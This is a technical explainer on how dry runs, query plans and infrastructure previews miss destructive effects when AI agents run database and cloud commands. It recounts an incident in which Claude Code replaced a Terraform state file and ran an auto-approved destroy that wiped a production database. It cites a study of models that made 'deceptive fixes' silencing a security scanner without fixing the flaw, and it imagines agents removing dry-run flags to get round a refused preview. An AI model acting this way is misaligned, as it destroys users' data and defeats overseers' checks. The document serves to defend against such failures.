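Requesting query plans in a read-only transaction is more reliable than filtering statements by their text. In such a transaction, PostgreSQL still prints the plan for a DELETE under plain `EXPLAIN`, but returns an error under `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which would otherwise run the deletion. A harness that allows every statement beginning with `EXPLAIN` would let that deletion through, and one that searches for the phrase `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` would miss the bracketed form, `EXPLAIN (BUFFERS, ANALYZE) DELETE ...`. Using an account without permission to delete doesn't work either, because PostgreSQL requires that permission even to show the plan for a DELETE.

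### MySQL and BigQuery

MySQL, another widely used database program, has an EXPLAIN command that also accepts DELETE statements. The `rows` column in its output estimates how many rows MySQL will examine, which may be far more than it will delete. An ordinary index doesn't help with a pattern like `'%test%'`, so MySQL would read the whole table and the column would show about 10,000. Someone who took this for the number of deletions would be alarmed for the wrong reason, while the top line of PostgreSQL's output would show them a zero.

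BigQuery, Google's service for analysing very large datasets, offers a dry run that checks a query and reports how many bytes it would process, without running it or charging for it. Many users pay according to how much data their queries read, so the dry run helps them control spending, but it gives little idea of what a deletion would destroy. On a table without partitions or a special sort order, the number of bytes depends on which columns BigQuery has to read, so a DELETE that matches one customer can produce the same figure as one that matches thousands.

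### What it means when an agent's query passes

Agents that work with databases mostly use EXPLAIN to check that a query is valid or won't take too long. For example, Tessl publishes an instruction file on EXPLAIN for agents that work with PostgreSQL. The file describes the command as a tool for diagnosing slow queries and repeats the warning that ANALYZE executes the statement.

If EXPLAIN succeeds, the statement is grammatically correct and the tables and columns it names exist. This is useful because language models do invent column names. But like the validity check in Exchange, EXPLAIN accepts a well-formed statement even if its selector is too broad or it goes to the wrong database.

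A successful EXPLAIN check does little to lower the risk of deleting the wrong rows. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of an agent's DELETE statements would hit the wrong rows, and EXPLAIN accepts 95% of those along with all the correct ones. Out of 1,000 statements, 995 pass, and 95 of these are wrong, so the risk falls only from 10% to about 9.5%.

Checks on the plan's contents can be more effective. A harness could block any DELETE that has no filter, or whose scan is estimated to return far more rows than expected. These rules would catch the worst mistakes, but the shop's statement would pass both because it has a filter and a plausible estimate.

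An experiment in *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) suggests how many wrong queries can pass a stricter test than EXPLAIN. Ijaz built a system that turns plain-English questions into PostgreSQL queries. It runs each query and accepts it if it returns at least one row without an error. Otherwise, a language model tries to correct the query, up to five times in the full version. The system does not use the model's own assessment of whether the query is right.

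A query can run and return data without answering the question. On 437 questions from BIRD, a benchmark based on large real-world databases, the best of five open-weight models answered 49.0% correctly. The other 51% include questions for which no query ever returned a row, so the error rate among accepted queries may be lower. According to Ijaz, more specialised systems reach about 73% on the benchmark's development set, and current frontier models would probably do better than the five tested.

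The test also rejected correct queries when the right answer was an empty result. The system then asked the model for a correction, and the model sometimes replaced the correct query with a wrong one. Depending on the model, 17 to 24 BIRD questions went from right to wrong through this or similar failures.

Ijaz protects the data with a read-only database connection rather than with this test. If the model writes a DELETE or a DROP, PostgreSQL rejects it.

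## Dry-run modes and what they leave out

A query plan mainly describes how a database would search for rows. A dry run comes from the program that would carry out the operation, so it can also cover commands such as deleting a folder or shutting down a server. However, some dry runs stop much earlier than others.

### How a dry run is built

Programmers usually build a dry run by putting a condition around each change. A clean-up script might contain this loop:

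```
for file in matching_files:
    if dry_run:
        print("would delete", file)
    else:
        delete(file)
```

A simple dry run, such as `git clean -n` or `aws s3 rm --dryrun`, uses the same code to find files as the real run, so both select the same files if nothing changes in between. Nobody has to copy a selector from one command to another.

PowerShell has a standard check for dry runs, called `ShouldProcess`. If the user adds `-WhatIf`, `ShouldProcess` prints a description of the change and returns `false`, and the function skips the change. Marquette recommends placing the call as close to the change as possible, so that the preparation and error checks still run and the user sees any errors they produce.

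The programmer writes the description that `ShouldProcess` prints, and PowerShell does not compare it with the code that follows, so it can be wrong. Any change outside the `ShouldProcess` condition happens in a dry run as well as a real run. In a dry run, code after a skipped change runs on a system where that change never took place. The dry run also can't reveal an error that only the change would cause.

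### How far different dry runs go

| What the dry run does | What a successful result means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the request or command | The program could work out what to send or run | `kubectl` with `--dry-run=client` |
| Checks permission | The account may carry out the operation | Amazon EC2 |
| Checks permission and parameters | The request is also correctly formed | Amazon KMS |
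| Does everything except the final write | Nothing before the write causes an error | `kubectl` with `--dry-run=server` |

A dry run in EC2, Amazon's service for renting servers, completes the permission check and then stops, according to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*. It returns `DryRunOperation` if the user may carry out the operation and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. AWS recommends it for testing permissions, such as whether a user can terminate a particular server. The result can be wrong just after an administrator has changed the permissions, so AWS advises waiting five minutes before testing.

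Suppose the shop rents one server for tests and another for its live website, and the agent's account has permission to terminate both. The employee wants to get rid of the test server, but the agent has the live server's identifier. The dry run returns `DryRunOperation`, just as it would for the test server. It doesn't show what the server is for or which disks EC2 would delete along with it. An agent used to dry runs in other tools could easily take this result to mean that the operation is safe.

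Other Amazon services use the same name for a more thorough check. KMS, which manages encryption keys, has separate error codes for a missing permission and an incorrect parameter. Kinesis Data Streams gained a dry run on 1 September 2026. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026) describes it as checking only whether a request would succeed, without reading or writing any data.

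### A Kubernetes dry run step by step

Kubernetes has two dry-run modes that are easy to confuse. People and agents usually control it through `kubectl`, a program that sends requests to the Kubernetes API server, which checks and stores every object.

With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` prints the object it would send without sending it. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* calls this a weak test because the request never reaches the API server, and some checks run only there. For example, installations can add their own types of object, and only the server validates the names of those objects.

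With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl` sends the request with a mark that tells the server not to save the result. Suppose the shop's agent wants to change the Deployment that runs the website. The server handles the request as follows:

1. It checks whether the agent's account may make the real change.
2. It merges the change with the existing object and fills in default values for missing fields.
3. It sends the object to the installation's mutating webhooks, outside programs that can alter a request. One of them might add a logging program to everything the shop runs.
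4. It validates the altered object and then sends it to the validating webhooks, which can reject the request but not alter it.
5. It skips the write and returns the object it would have stored.

Under Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for server-side dry run, the storage layer saves nothing but still checks whether an object exists. Trying to create an object that already exists, or update one that doesn't, returns the same error as a real request. The document also keeps plain `--dry-run` as the name of the client-side version, although it acknowledges that the server-side version often matched what people expected. An agent that passes `--dry-run` without a value can therefore get the weaker client-side check.

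A Kubernetes dry run returns an object that is close to the real one but not identical. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server generates some new values for each request, including random names, unique identifiers and the network addresses it assigns to services. An agent should not copy an address from a dry run into another program's settings, because the real request will probably produce a different one.

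It is hard to see what would change in a large object, so `kubectl diff` compares the dry-run result with the live object and prints only the differences, including any that defaults or webhooks introduce. The first version didn't show the changes that matter most here, which are the deletions `kubectl apply` can make when objects are missing from the new configuration.

Like PostgreSQL's query plans, a dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so ordinary permissions can't let an agent preview deletions without also letting it carry them out. A validating webhook could reject every real deletion from the agent's account while allowing dry runs, because the server passes it the sender's identity and whether the request is a dry run.

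### Why webhooks can block a dry run

Some webhooks do more than alter or reject requests. For example, one might reserve an address in a company's network register whenever someone creates a service. If Kubernetes called that webhook during a dry run, the webhook would reserve an address for a service that doesn't exist.

The API server can't detect whether a webhook has side effects, so the webhook's configuration has to declare it. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two values. `None` means the webhook never has side effects. `NoneOnDryRun` means it may have them but suppresses them during a dry run. If a webhook that applies to the request declares neither value, the server rejects the dry run without calling the webhook.

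A user of Elastic's operator, which runs the search program Elasticsearch on Kubernetes, reported this refusal in *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*. The error said that a webhook "does not support dry run", and the configuration listed the side effects of all nine webhooks as "Unknown". According to a reply, Elastic offered two ways to install the operator. One set the declaration correctly on versions of Kubernetes that supported it. The other used a single file that left the declaration out because the file also had to work on older versions, which did not recognise it. The user could fix the problem by editing the declaration.

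Refusing the dry run is the safer choice, since a dry run that changes something is worse than no dry run. But the agent then gets an error from the preview while the real command still works. If its goal is to complete the task, it may remove `--dry-run=server` and try again. The protection also depends on webhooks' side effects being declared accurately. Kubernetes dry runs are supposed to have no side effects, but a webhook wrongly declared as `None` would still reserve the address.

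### What happens after the write

Kubernetes does much of its work after storing an object. Programs called controllers watch the stored objects and start, change or delete things until the system matches what those objects specify. When someone stores a new Deployment, for instance, controllers create its pods. A server-side dry run stores nothing, so it doesn't trigger the controllers.

*Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* lists what a dry run leaves out in Knative, an extension for running web services on Kubernetes. The dry run starts no pods and doesn't test whether the service would become ready. It also doesn't contact the external registry that stores the service's image, the packaged program it runs. If an agent mistypes the image's name, the dry run can succeed and the real service can then fail to start.

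For deletions the gap is more serious. Kubernetes groups objects into namespaces, and deleting a namespace also deletes everything in it. Suppose the employee asks the agent to remove the shop's old `staging` namespace, and someone has since put the database for customer reviews there. The agent runs:

`kubectl delete namespace staging --dry-run=server`

The result lists only the namespace. In the real run, a controller would find and delete the objects inside it, including the claim for the database's disk, and the disk would often be deleted too. As with the shop's 900 orders, the preview leaves out the most valuable data. Listing the namespace's contents would have been more informative than the most complete dry run Kubernetes offers.

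A write can still fail after a successful dry run. Another user may change the object at the same moment, causing a conflict, or the server may lose power before it saves anything.

### Dry-run options that have no effect

Many commands without a dry-run mode reject the option with an error, which does no harm. A command that accepts the option and ignores it is far more dangerous.

Mongstad (2021), in *Powershell -WhatIf parameter was ignored*, describes running `Format-Volume` with `-WhatIf` to see what it would do to drive D. The command formatted the drive. The accepted reply on Microsoft's forum called this a likely bug, but added that the documentation might be wrong to list the option. The thread ends without an official explanation.

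Microsoft says `-WhatIf` is available only if a command's creator has implemented it, and suggests checking the command's help. That check would not reveal the problem with `Format-Volume`, because Microsoft's page for the command lists the option. In a similar report, *New-SmbShare doesn't respect -WhatIf switch?*, a user added `-WhatIf` to a command that shares a folder over the network, and Windows created the share anyway. Both commands work through CIM, a Windows management interface. The option may get lost there, but neither report establishes the cause.

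Marquette explains a more general fault. When a PowerShell function runs in `-WhatIf` mode, the functions it calls normally inherit the mode, but not when a function in one script module (a package of PowerShell code) calls a function in another. Suppose the shop has a function `Remove-TestData` in one module that calls `Remove-UserFolder` in a second. Each respects `-WhatIf` when tested alone, but if the agent runs `Remove-TestData -WhatIf`, the inner function can actually delete the folders. Marquette's remedy is to pass the setting explicitly in every call.

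Agents face an additional risk because they often guess at options. Many home-made shell scripts ignore their arguments, so `cleanup.sh --dry-run` does the same thing as `cleanup.sh`. Before relying on an unfamiliar option, an agent can read the script or try the option on a folder that contains nothing of value.

### Dry runs that still make changes

In some programs, a dry run carries out part of the work by design. GNU Make, a widely used program for building software, reads a makefile that lists the targets to build and a recipe of shell commands for each. With `make -n`, Make prints the commands instead of running them. According to the GNU manual, however, it still runs any recipe line that begins with a plus sign or contains `$(MAKE)`, as well as recipes that update other makefiles the project includes.

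In large projects, one makefile often starts Make again in a subfolder. The outer Make can't show what the inner one would do without starting it, so it runs lines containing `$(MAKE)` even with `-n`. It passes `-n` on, so the inner Make also only prints its commands.

The trouble is that the shell runs the whole line. Suppose the shop's makefile contains this recipe:

```
reset:
	$(MAKE) clean && rm -rf uploads
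```

If the agent runs `make -n reset`, the inner Make prints the commands for `clean` and finishes without an error. The shell then runs `rm -rf uploads`, which `-n` does not affect, and deletes the customers' uploads. If the two commands were on separate lines, Make would print the second one without running it.

The exception for included files has also surprised users. In *dry-run (-n) has no effect with include file generation* (2008), a user complains that `make -n` generated missing files, although according to the help text it would only print commands. Make needs those files to work out the rest of the build, and someone replied that this behaviour was more useful to more people.

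*JDK 8015647* records the same contradiction in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. The help text described `-n` as a dry run, but `make -n all` started building. The project closed the report as a duplicate of a bug about compilation errors that did not stop the build, and resolved that bug. Starting a build by accident is usually harmless, but an agent can't tell from the option's name whether a particular makefile also uses lines that run despite `-n` to delete or publish something.

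### Steps that depend on a skipped step

A dry run of several steps has to describe the later ones without the results of the earlier ones. *GNU Make bug report* (Sumegi, 2022) describes a makefile that created a folder called `logs`, then started Make again and used `tee` to copy the output into a file in that folder. The real run worked. In the dry run, Make printed the `mkdir` command without running it, but it did run the line containing `$(MAKE)`, including `tee`. Because the folder didn't exist, `tee` failed and the dry run ended with an error. This caused false alarms in release checks that relied on `make -n`.

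If an earlier build had left a `logs` folder behind, `tee` would have overwritten the real log with the dry run's output, which would have been worse than the false alarm.

In reply, Smith (2022) argued in *Re* that this was not a bug and that Make could not do any better. People who write recipes have to allow for `-n`. Smith suggested leaving out `tee` during a dry run, or putting a plus sign in front of the command that creates the folder, which solves the problem by making the dry run actually create it.

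Ansible, a program that configures groups of machines, has the same difficulty. Each task in a playbook, Ansible's set of instructions, uses a module, such as one for editing files. Ansible's *Validating tasks* describes check mode, in which modules report the changes they would have made. A module that doesn't support check mode does nothing and reports nothing. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* names two common modules that Ansible skips, `shell` and `command`, which run whatever command the playbook gives them. A module's author declares support for check mode in the module's code. In *How to document support for check mode for a module*, Maier (2021) asked where to document that support and knew of no standard place.

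Suppose the shop's agent writes a playbook with two tasks. One uses `shell` to install a new version of the website, and the other deletes the old version's folder, including its uploaded images, if the first task changed anything. In check mode, Ansible skips the shell command, so the first task changes nothing, the second doesn't run, and the output shows no deletion. In the real run, Ansible installs the new version and then deletes the folder. Someone reading the check-mode output would have to notice the word "skipping" and work out what the skipped task would have led to.

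Ansible runs a task marked `check_mode: false` even in check mode. This works well for a task that only reads something, such as the current version number, but if the task makes changes, the dry run makes them too. Make's plus sign has the same drawback. An agent that adds `check_mode: false` to get rid of an error in check mode could therefore install the new website while supposedly previewing it.

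Kubernetes also has this problem when a set of files creates a namespace and then puts objects in it. The server handles each dry-run request separately and doesn't save the namespace, so the requests to create the objects fail with an error that the real run would not produce.

### When the real run turns out differently

`rsync` copies files between folders or machines, and with `--delete` it also removes destination files that the source doesn't have. An agent that gives it the wrong source folder can empty a backup. With `-n`, `rsync` does a trial run that changes nothing, and adding `--itemize-changes` lists each file it would create, update or delete.

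The *rsync(1)* manual sets an unusually strict standard by requiring this list to be exactly the same in the dry run and the real run that follows, "barring intentional trickery and system call failures". Any other difference counts as a bug. This standard is easier to meet for `rsync` than for Ansible, because `rsync` performs one kind of task and doesn't run arbitrary commands whose results decide the next step.

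The exception for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, is still broad. A dry run doesn't send file contents, so it can't reveal that the destination disk will fill up partway through the real run, which may already have deleted files by then. A dry run also underreports the data sent and received, so an agent shouldn't use those statistics to estimate how long a transfer will take or how much space it needs.

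Make's dry run can also list too much. Sam (2016) reported a makefile for which `make -n` printed commands that a real run didn't execute. This can happen because Make determines what to rebuild by comparing files' modification times. If a recipe leaves its file untouched during a real run, Make can skip the steps that depend on that file. A dry run doesn't execute the recipe, so Make treats the file as changed and lists those steps anyway. People who see false alarms in a preview may stop reading it carefully.

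A successful dry run can also look like a real one. Shandelman (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, describes repeatedly mistaking a dry run for a real transfer because the output of `rsync -n` seemed identical, then discovering that the files had not been copied. An agent that made the same mistake could delete the originals to free space and lose the files. Amazon's KMS avoids this confusion by returning an error for every dry run, even when the real request would succeed.

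## Saved infrastructure plans

A dry run prints its findings, and the real run then works everything out again. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for infrastructure as code, can instead save its preview in a file and later carry out that saved plan. With infrastructure as code, people describe servers, databases and networks in text files instead of setting them up by hand, and the tool creates, changes or deletes objects in the cloud until they match the descriptions.

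### How Terraform makes a plan

The text files are Terraform's configuration. Terraform also keeps a state file, its record of the objects it manages, which links each name in the configuration to a real object, such as one particular database at Amazon. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, planning works roughly like this:

1. Terraform reads the configuration and the state file.
2. It asks the cloud for the current settings of every object in the state file. This step is the refresh.
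3. It compares the refreshed record with the configuration.
4. It prints the changes that would make the objects match the configuration, without making them.

Terraform does not search the cloud for objects that are missing from its record. What it proposes depends on where an object appears:

| In the configuration | In the state file | What the plan proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No change, a change in place, or a replacement |
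| Yes | No | Create the object |
| No | Yes | Destroy the object |
| No | No | Nothing, even if the object exists |

If the state file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, including resources that are already running. Similarly, when the reader of HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* sets the wrong region, Terraform reports that a running server "has been deleted". HashiCorp also warns that some cloud services return "not found" when an account lacks permission to read an object, so Terraform plans to create it again.

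The refresh can also miss changes. For example, a cloud service may never return a stored password, so Terraform can't detect a change to it. The plan may also omit changes that the refresh does find. According to IBM, which owns HashiCorp, plans since Terraform 1.2 show outside changes only if they relate to a proposed modification.

### A plan that replaces a database

Suppose the shop manages its database with Terraform, and the employee asks the agent to encrypt it. The agent changes one setting from `false` to `true`. An abridged plan would look like this:

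```
  # aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ address           = "shop.c1x2.rds.amazonaws.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

`~` marks a changed value, and `-/+` means Terraform would destroy the object and then create a new one. Amazon can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would replace the shop's database with an encrypted but empty one, and the shop would lose its customer and order records.

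The plan shows that the database will be deleted, which nobody asked for and which isn't apparent from the changed line of configuration. However, it lists the database as a single object, with no information about the rows inside. Someone who checks only that encryption goes from `false` to `true` will see exactly the change they requested, and may take "replaced" to mean that nothing will be lost.

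A program can check for this more reliably. Terraform can print a saved plan as JSON, which lists a replacement as the actions "delete" and "create". A harness could hold every plan that contains "delete" until a person has looked at it. The harness would have to search the whole list of actions, because Terraform can also be set to create the new object first, which reverses the order.

That rule would still miss in-place changes that delete data. If the agent reduced the retention period for the database's automatic backups from seven days to zero, Amazon would delete the existing backups, but the plan would end with "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy".

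### Values known after apply

Terraform writes "known after apply" for values that it can't determine in advance. The cloud provider may assign a value, such as the new database's address, during the real run, or the value may depend on another object that doesn't exist yet. A reviewer can't tell from the plan above whether programs that use the old address would still work.

HashiCorp's design document *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* sets stricter rules for the other values. If the plan shows a definite value, the object must have that value after the plan is applied. An unknown value may become any value of the right type.

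Terraform enforces this in two stages. During the real run, it plans each object again once that object's dependencies are ready, and reports an error if a definite value has changed. At that point it has not yet changed the object, though it may have changed others. After changing the object, it compares the result with the plan, but an error at this stage comes too late to prevent the change. Plugins built with Terraform's original development kit are exempt from some of these errors.

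Unknown values also cause false alarms. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes configurations in which a lookup must wait for another object to change. Terraform can't perform the lookup while planning, so it marks everything that uses the result as possibly changing. The real run may change less than the plan showed.

### Speculative and saved plans

HashiCorp calls a plan speculative if it only describes changes and nobody can apply it as it stands. The commands differ in whether anyone gets to see the plan that Terraform carries out:

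| Command | What happens |
|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | Terraform prints a speculative plan |
| `terraform apply` | Terraform makes a new plan, asks for approval and carries it out |
| `terraform apply -auto-approve` | Terraform makes a new plan and carries it out without asking |
| `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, then `terraform apply tfplan` | Terraform saves a plan, then carries out that plan without asking |

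An agent might show the employee the output of `terraform plan`, get their approval and then run `terraform apply -auto-approve`. But the second command makes a new plan that the employee hasn't seen, and it may differ from the first if the configuration, the state file or the cloud resources have changed in the meantime. If the agent applies a saved plan instead, Terraform makes only the changes listed in that plan, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*.

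The last row has no prompt, which is easy to overlook. The tutorial warns that Terraform carries out a saved plan immediately, but its sample output for a saved destroy plan shows a prompt. A harness should not rely on a prompt, so the review must happen before the agent can run the second command.

`terraform show tfplan` prints the saved file, which can't be read directly. The file contains the whole configuration and any secrets in it, including values that Terraform hides on screen. An agent that reads the JSON version could see the database password.

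HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* mentions creating a saved plan with read-only credentials and applying it with different ones, which would let an agent prepare a deletion that only a person can carry out. This is an advantage over PostgreSQL's query plans and Kubernetes' dry runs, which require permission to make the real change. Terraform can't check that both sets of credentials lead to the same cloud account, so whoever sets this up has to make sure they do. Planning can also have side effects, because a configuration can include lookups that run programs on the local machine.

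### When a saved plan is out of date

Terraform gives each version of the state file a serial number, which rises with every new version, and a lineage, which stays the same throughout a series of versions. According to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error*, a saved plan records both values, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan unless both match the latest state file. If the serial number differs, Terraform reports the error "Saved plan is stale".

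HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, automatically discards a saved plan if someone changes the state before the plan is confirmed, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*.

The check sometimes seems too strict. kansberry got the error after another run that had made no changes, and the thread ends without explaining why. This does little harm, since the user only has to make a new plan. But in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user couldn't display a plan while Terraform was applying it, because `terraform show` returned the same error. Keeping the printed version as well lets users check later what they approved.

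A more serious gap is that the check covers only the state file. KodeKloud, a training company, notes that Terraform does not refresh its record of the cloud before it applies a saved plan. Suppose the agent saves a plan on Monday to destroy a server that nobody uses. On Tuesday, a colleague moves the database for customer reviews onto that server without using Terraform. The state file's serial number stays the same, so on Wednesday Terraform can still destroy the server and the reviews.

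### CloudFormation change sets and Azure what-if

CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool, manages a group of objects, called a stack, from a text file called a template. A change set is a stored preview of an update to a stack. CloudFormation makes the changes only when someone executes the change set, and it then removes the stack's other change sets because they no longer apply. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update. CloudFormation checks for common problems such as conflicting names, but some failures appear only during the update.

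A CloudFormation change set shows whether a resource would be replaced, with the values yes, no or conditional. In AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*, replacement is conditional when a server's type changes, and the reader has to look up the conditions in the documentation for that setting. An agent that stops only when replacement is certain would miss a possible replacement.

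An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one and ignores drift (changes people made outside CloudFormation). If an administrator blocks an attacker by editing a firewall rule on Amazon's website, an ordinary change set would not show that the next update would undo the fix. In November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the objects' actual settings.

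Executing a drift-aware change set, however, also brings drifted objects back into line with the template, even where the template hasn't changed, and recreates objects that people have deleted. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* names exceptions, where CloudFormation compares the template with the last deployment instead of the actual value. It does this for passwords and other secrets, and for whole types of object, including 27 on a published list.

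Microsoft's what-if operation previews deployments to its cloud, Azure. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* calls some of the results "noise". For example, what-if can report that a deployment will delete a setting that Azure will instead reset to its default. It also reports a change for every setting that uses a certain function to look up a value, because it compares the current value with the formula's text instead of its result.

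What-if's omissions are more dangerous than its noise. It stops expanding nested templates (templates inside other templates) after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes. It labels everything left over "Ignore", the same label it gives objects that the deployment will leave alone, so a reader could mistake unanalysed objects for safe ones. What-if can also leave out a whole module, and versions of Azure's command-line program before 2.75.0 did so without a message.

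Microsoft discloses some of these gaps more openly, in the output. Its *Deployments* lists the label "Unsupported" for objects that what-if can't preview. Microsoft calls the accompanying validity check "best-effort" and says it can't detect errors in scripts that run during the deployment.

| Tool | What it compares with the new files | Can someone apply the preview itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform | The state file, refreshed from the cloud | Yes, if they saved it |
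| CloudFormation, ordinary change set | The previous template | Yes |
| CloudFormation, drift-aware change set | The previous template and most actual settings | Yes |
| Azure what-if | The actual settings, as far as it can resolve them | No, the deployment runs from the files |

What-if also normally requires the same permissions as the deployment. A newer option checks only for permission to read each object, which would suit an agent that is allowed to preview changes but not make them.

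### The DataTalks.Club incident

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the platform, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* lists the same losses, but its two reports are Grigorev's account and a news article about it, so it adds little independent evidence.

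Grigorev was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent recommended keeping the site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev added it to the platform's existing Terraform configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m., Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the running platform and started to recreate it. Grigorev noticed a long list of new objects, asked the agent why there were so many, and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some of them.

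Grigorev told the agent to find these duplicates with Amazon's command-line program and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, intending it as a reference for the comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform.

The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the clean-up this way and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every object in the state file. It argued that this would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not intervene. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the machine used for access. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects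 and course rankings.

Amazon's automatic snapshots (stored copies of the database) had disappeared too. A log showed that Amazon had made one at 2 a.m. that day, but Grigorev couldn't open it. Around midnight, Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. Amazon's staff confirmed that the command had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but they found one copy that customers couldn't see. They restored the database from that copy about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

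### What the plans showed and who looked at them

The first plan showed that something was wrong, because it proposed to create a platform that had been running for years. Grigorev recognised this as impossible, but saw the plan only after the agent had moved on to `terraform apply`. Reading the plan before that command would have prevented the duplicates, and therefore the clean-up that destroyed the platform.

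An automatic rule against deletions would not have stopped the first plan, because a plan made without a state file contains only objects to create. A rule that compared the number of new objects with the handful needed for a small website could have caught it.

No separate plan for the destroy command is mentioned in the account, and according to its timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. In that mode, Terraform normally still prints the plan but starts work immediately. Nobody seems to have examined the plan. Grigorev approved the agent's explanation, which described the duplicates, but the command acted on whatever was in the state file.

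Running `terraform plan -destroy` after the agent had swapped the state files would have listed the production database and the rest of the platform. A reader might still have mistaken these for the duplicates, which came from the same configuration and would have had the same names in Terraform. To tell them apart, the reader would have had to compare the cloud provider's identifiers or notice that the plan listed the whole platform, although the cancelled run had created only part of it.

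The plan would probably not have listed the snapshots separately, because automatic snapshots are not normally objects in the state file. Amazon deletes them with the database unless the deletion request specifies keeping them. Someone who relied on the backups, as Grigorev did, could have read the plan and approved it in the mistaken belief that the snapshots would survive.

Saving the destroy plan before the swap would have given a different kind of protection. Terraform had started a new state file on the new computer, and its lineage would have differed from the old file's. Once the agent replaced the new file with the old one, Terraform would have rejected the saved plan.

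Grigorev has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now reviews each plan before running it. Grigorev also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups that Terraform does not manage.

### Checking a model's repairs with plans

Grigorev could have recognised the mistake by reading a list of names. Other mistakes are harder to see in a plan. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) found this when testing whether language models can repair insecure Terraform configurations.

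They gave each model a configuration file and a warning from Checkov, a program that scans such files for security mistakes. The model had one attempt to fix the problem with as small a change as possible. The three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. Each produced 96 repairs, 28 of them for files with a planted defect and 68 for files from public projects. For Gemini, the main model in the study, the results were:

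| Check | Repairs that passed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Checkov no longer gives the original warning | 80 (83.3%) |
| Checkov gives no warnings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| `terraform validate` accepts the file's structure | 87 (90.6%) |
| `terraform plan` produces a plan | 38 (39.6%) |
| The plan can be compared with one for the original file | 37 (38.5%) |

At least 49 repairs passed the structural check but did not produce a plan. Planning is the stricter test, but this figure is weak evidence about the models, because many of the public files depended on components that the test environment lacked and would not have produced a plan before the repair either. When Alsaid and colleagues supplied substitutes, the number of public files that reached the comparison rose from 14 to 45 out of 68.

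People then examined the 37 repairs that had reached the comparison without this help. All 23 repairs of planted defects were sound. Of the 14 repairs to public files, 3 were sound, 1 did not remove the warning, and 10 removed the warning but not the problem. GPT-4o removed only the warning in 9 of 14 repairs, and Claude did so in 8 of 14. Alsaid and colleagues call such repairs "deceptive fixes", although they found no evidence that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

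Nine of Gemini's ten cases involved the same Checkov rule, which warns about permissions that apply to `*`, meaning every object in the account. The model rearranged the text so that the asterisk no longer appeared where Checkov checks for it, but the broad permission remained.

All ten of these repairs passed every automated check, including the comparison of plans. But the asterisk was visible in the plan, so people who knew what the rule was for could find it. Alsaid and colleagues also wrote a short filter that searches a plan's JSON for such permissions. It catches nine of the ten, but they designed it with these cases in mind, so it needs testing on others.

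People also examined 31 public-file repairs with the substitutes in place, and none was a deceptive fix. If these files are additional to the 14, as the totals suggest, the share of deceptive fixes falls from 10 in 14 to 10 in 45, or 22%. Even that figure is a poor guide to other kinds of repair, because the deceptive fixes were concentrated in one rule.

The study also used made-up login details and never connected to a cloud service. Its plans could show which permissions a repair would set up, but not whether the repair would replace a running database.

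## Trying the change in a transaction or on a copy

An agent can rehearse a change by making it in a database transaction that it then rolls back, or on a copy of the data that it then discards. In a rehearsal the agent makes the change, whereas a Terraform plan only predicts it.

Trying the change in a transaction or on a copy is the most faithful kind of preview, because the program that would carry out the operation actually performs it. Triggers run, cascades delete rows, and errors appear that a dry run would never reach. Later steps can also use the results of earlier ones, unlike in a dry run with Make or Ansible.

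### The shop's DELETE in a transaction

`BEGIN` opens a transaction in PostgreSQL. From then on, only the session that makes a change can see it. `COMMIT` makes all the changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` cancels them. The agent could rehearse its statement like this:

```
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
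ROLLBACK;
```

The first count returns 60,000 orders. The deletion ends with the message `DELETE 180`, and the second count returns 59,100, so deleting the 180 customers also deleted 900 orders. Neither the list of customers nor the query plan showed these orders. The rollback restores all 180 customers and their orders.

With `REPEATABLE READ`, the agent doesn't see changes that others commit after its first count. With PostgreSQL's default setting, an order placed between the two counts would be included in the second, and the agent would find 899 orders missing instead of 900.

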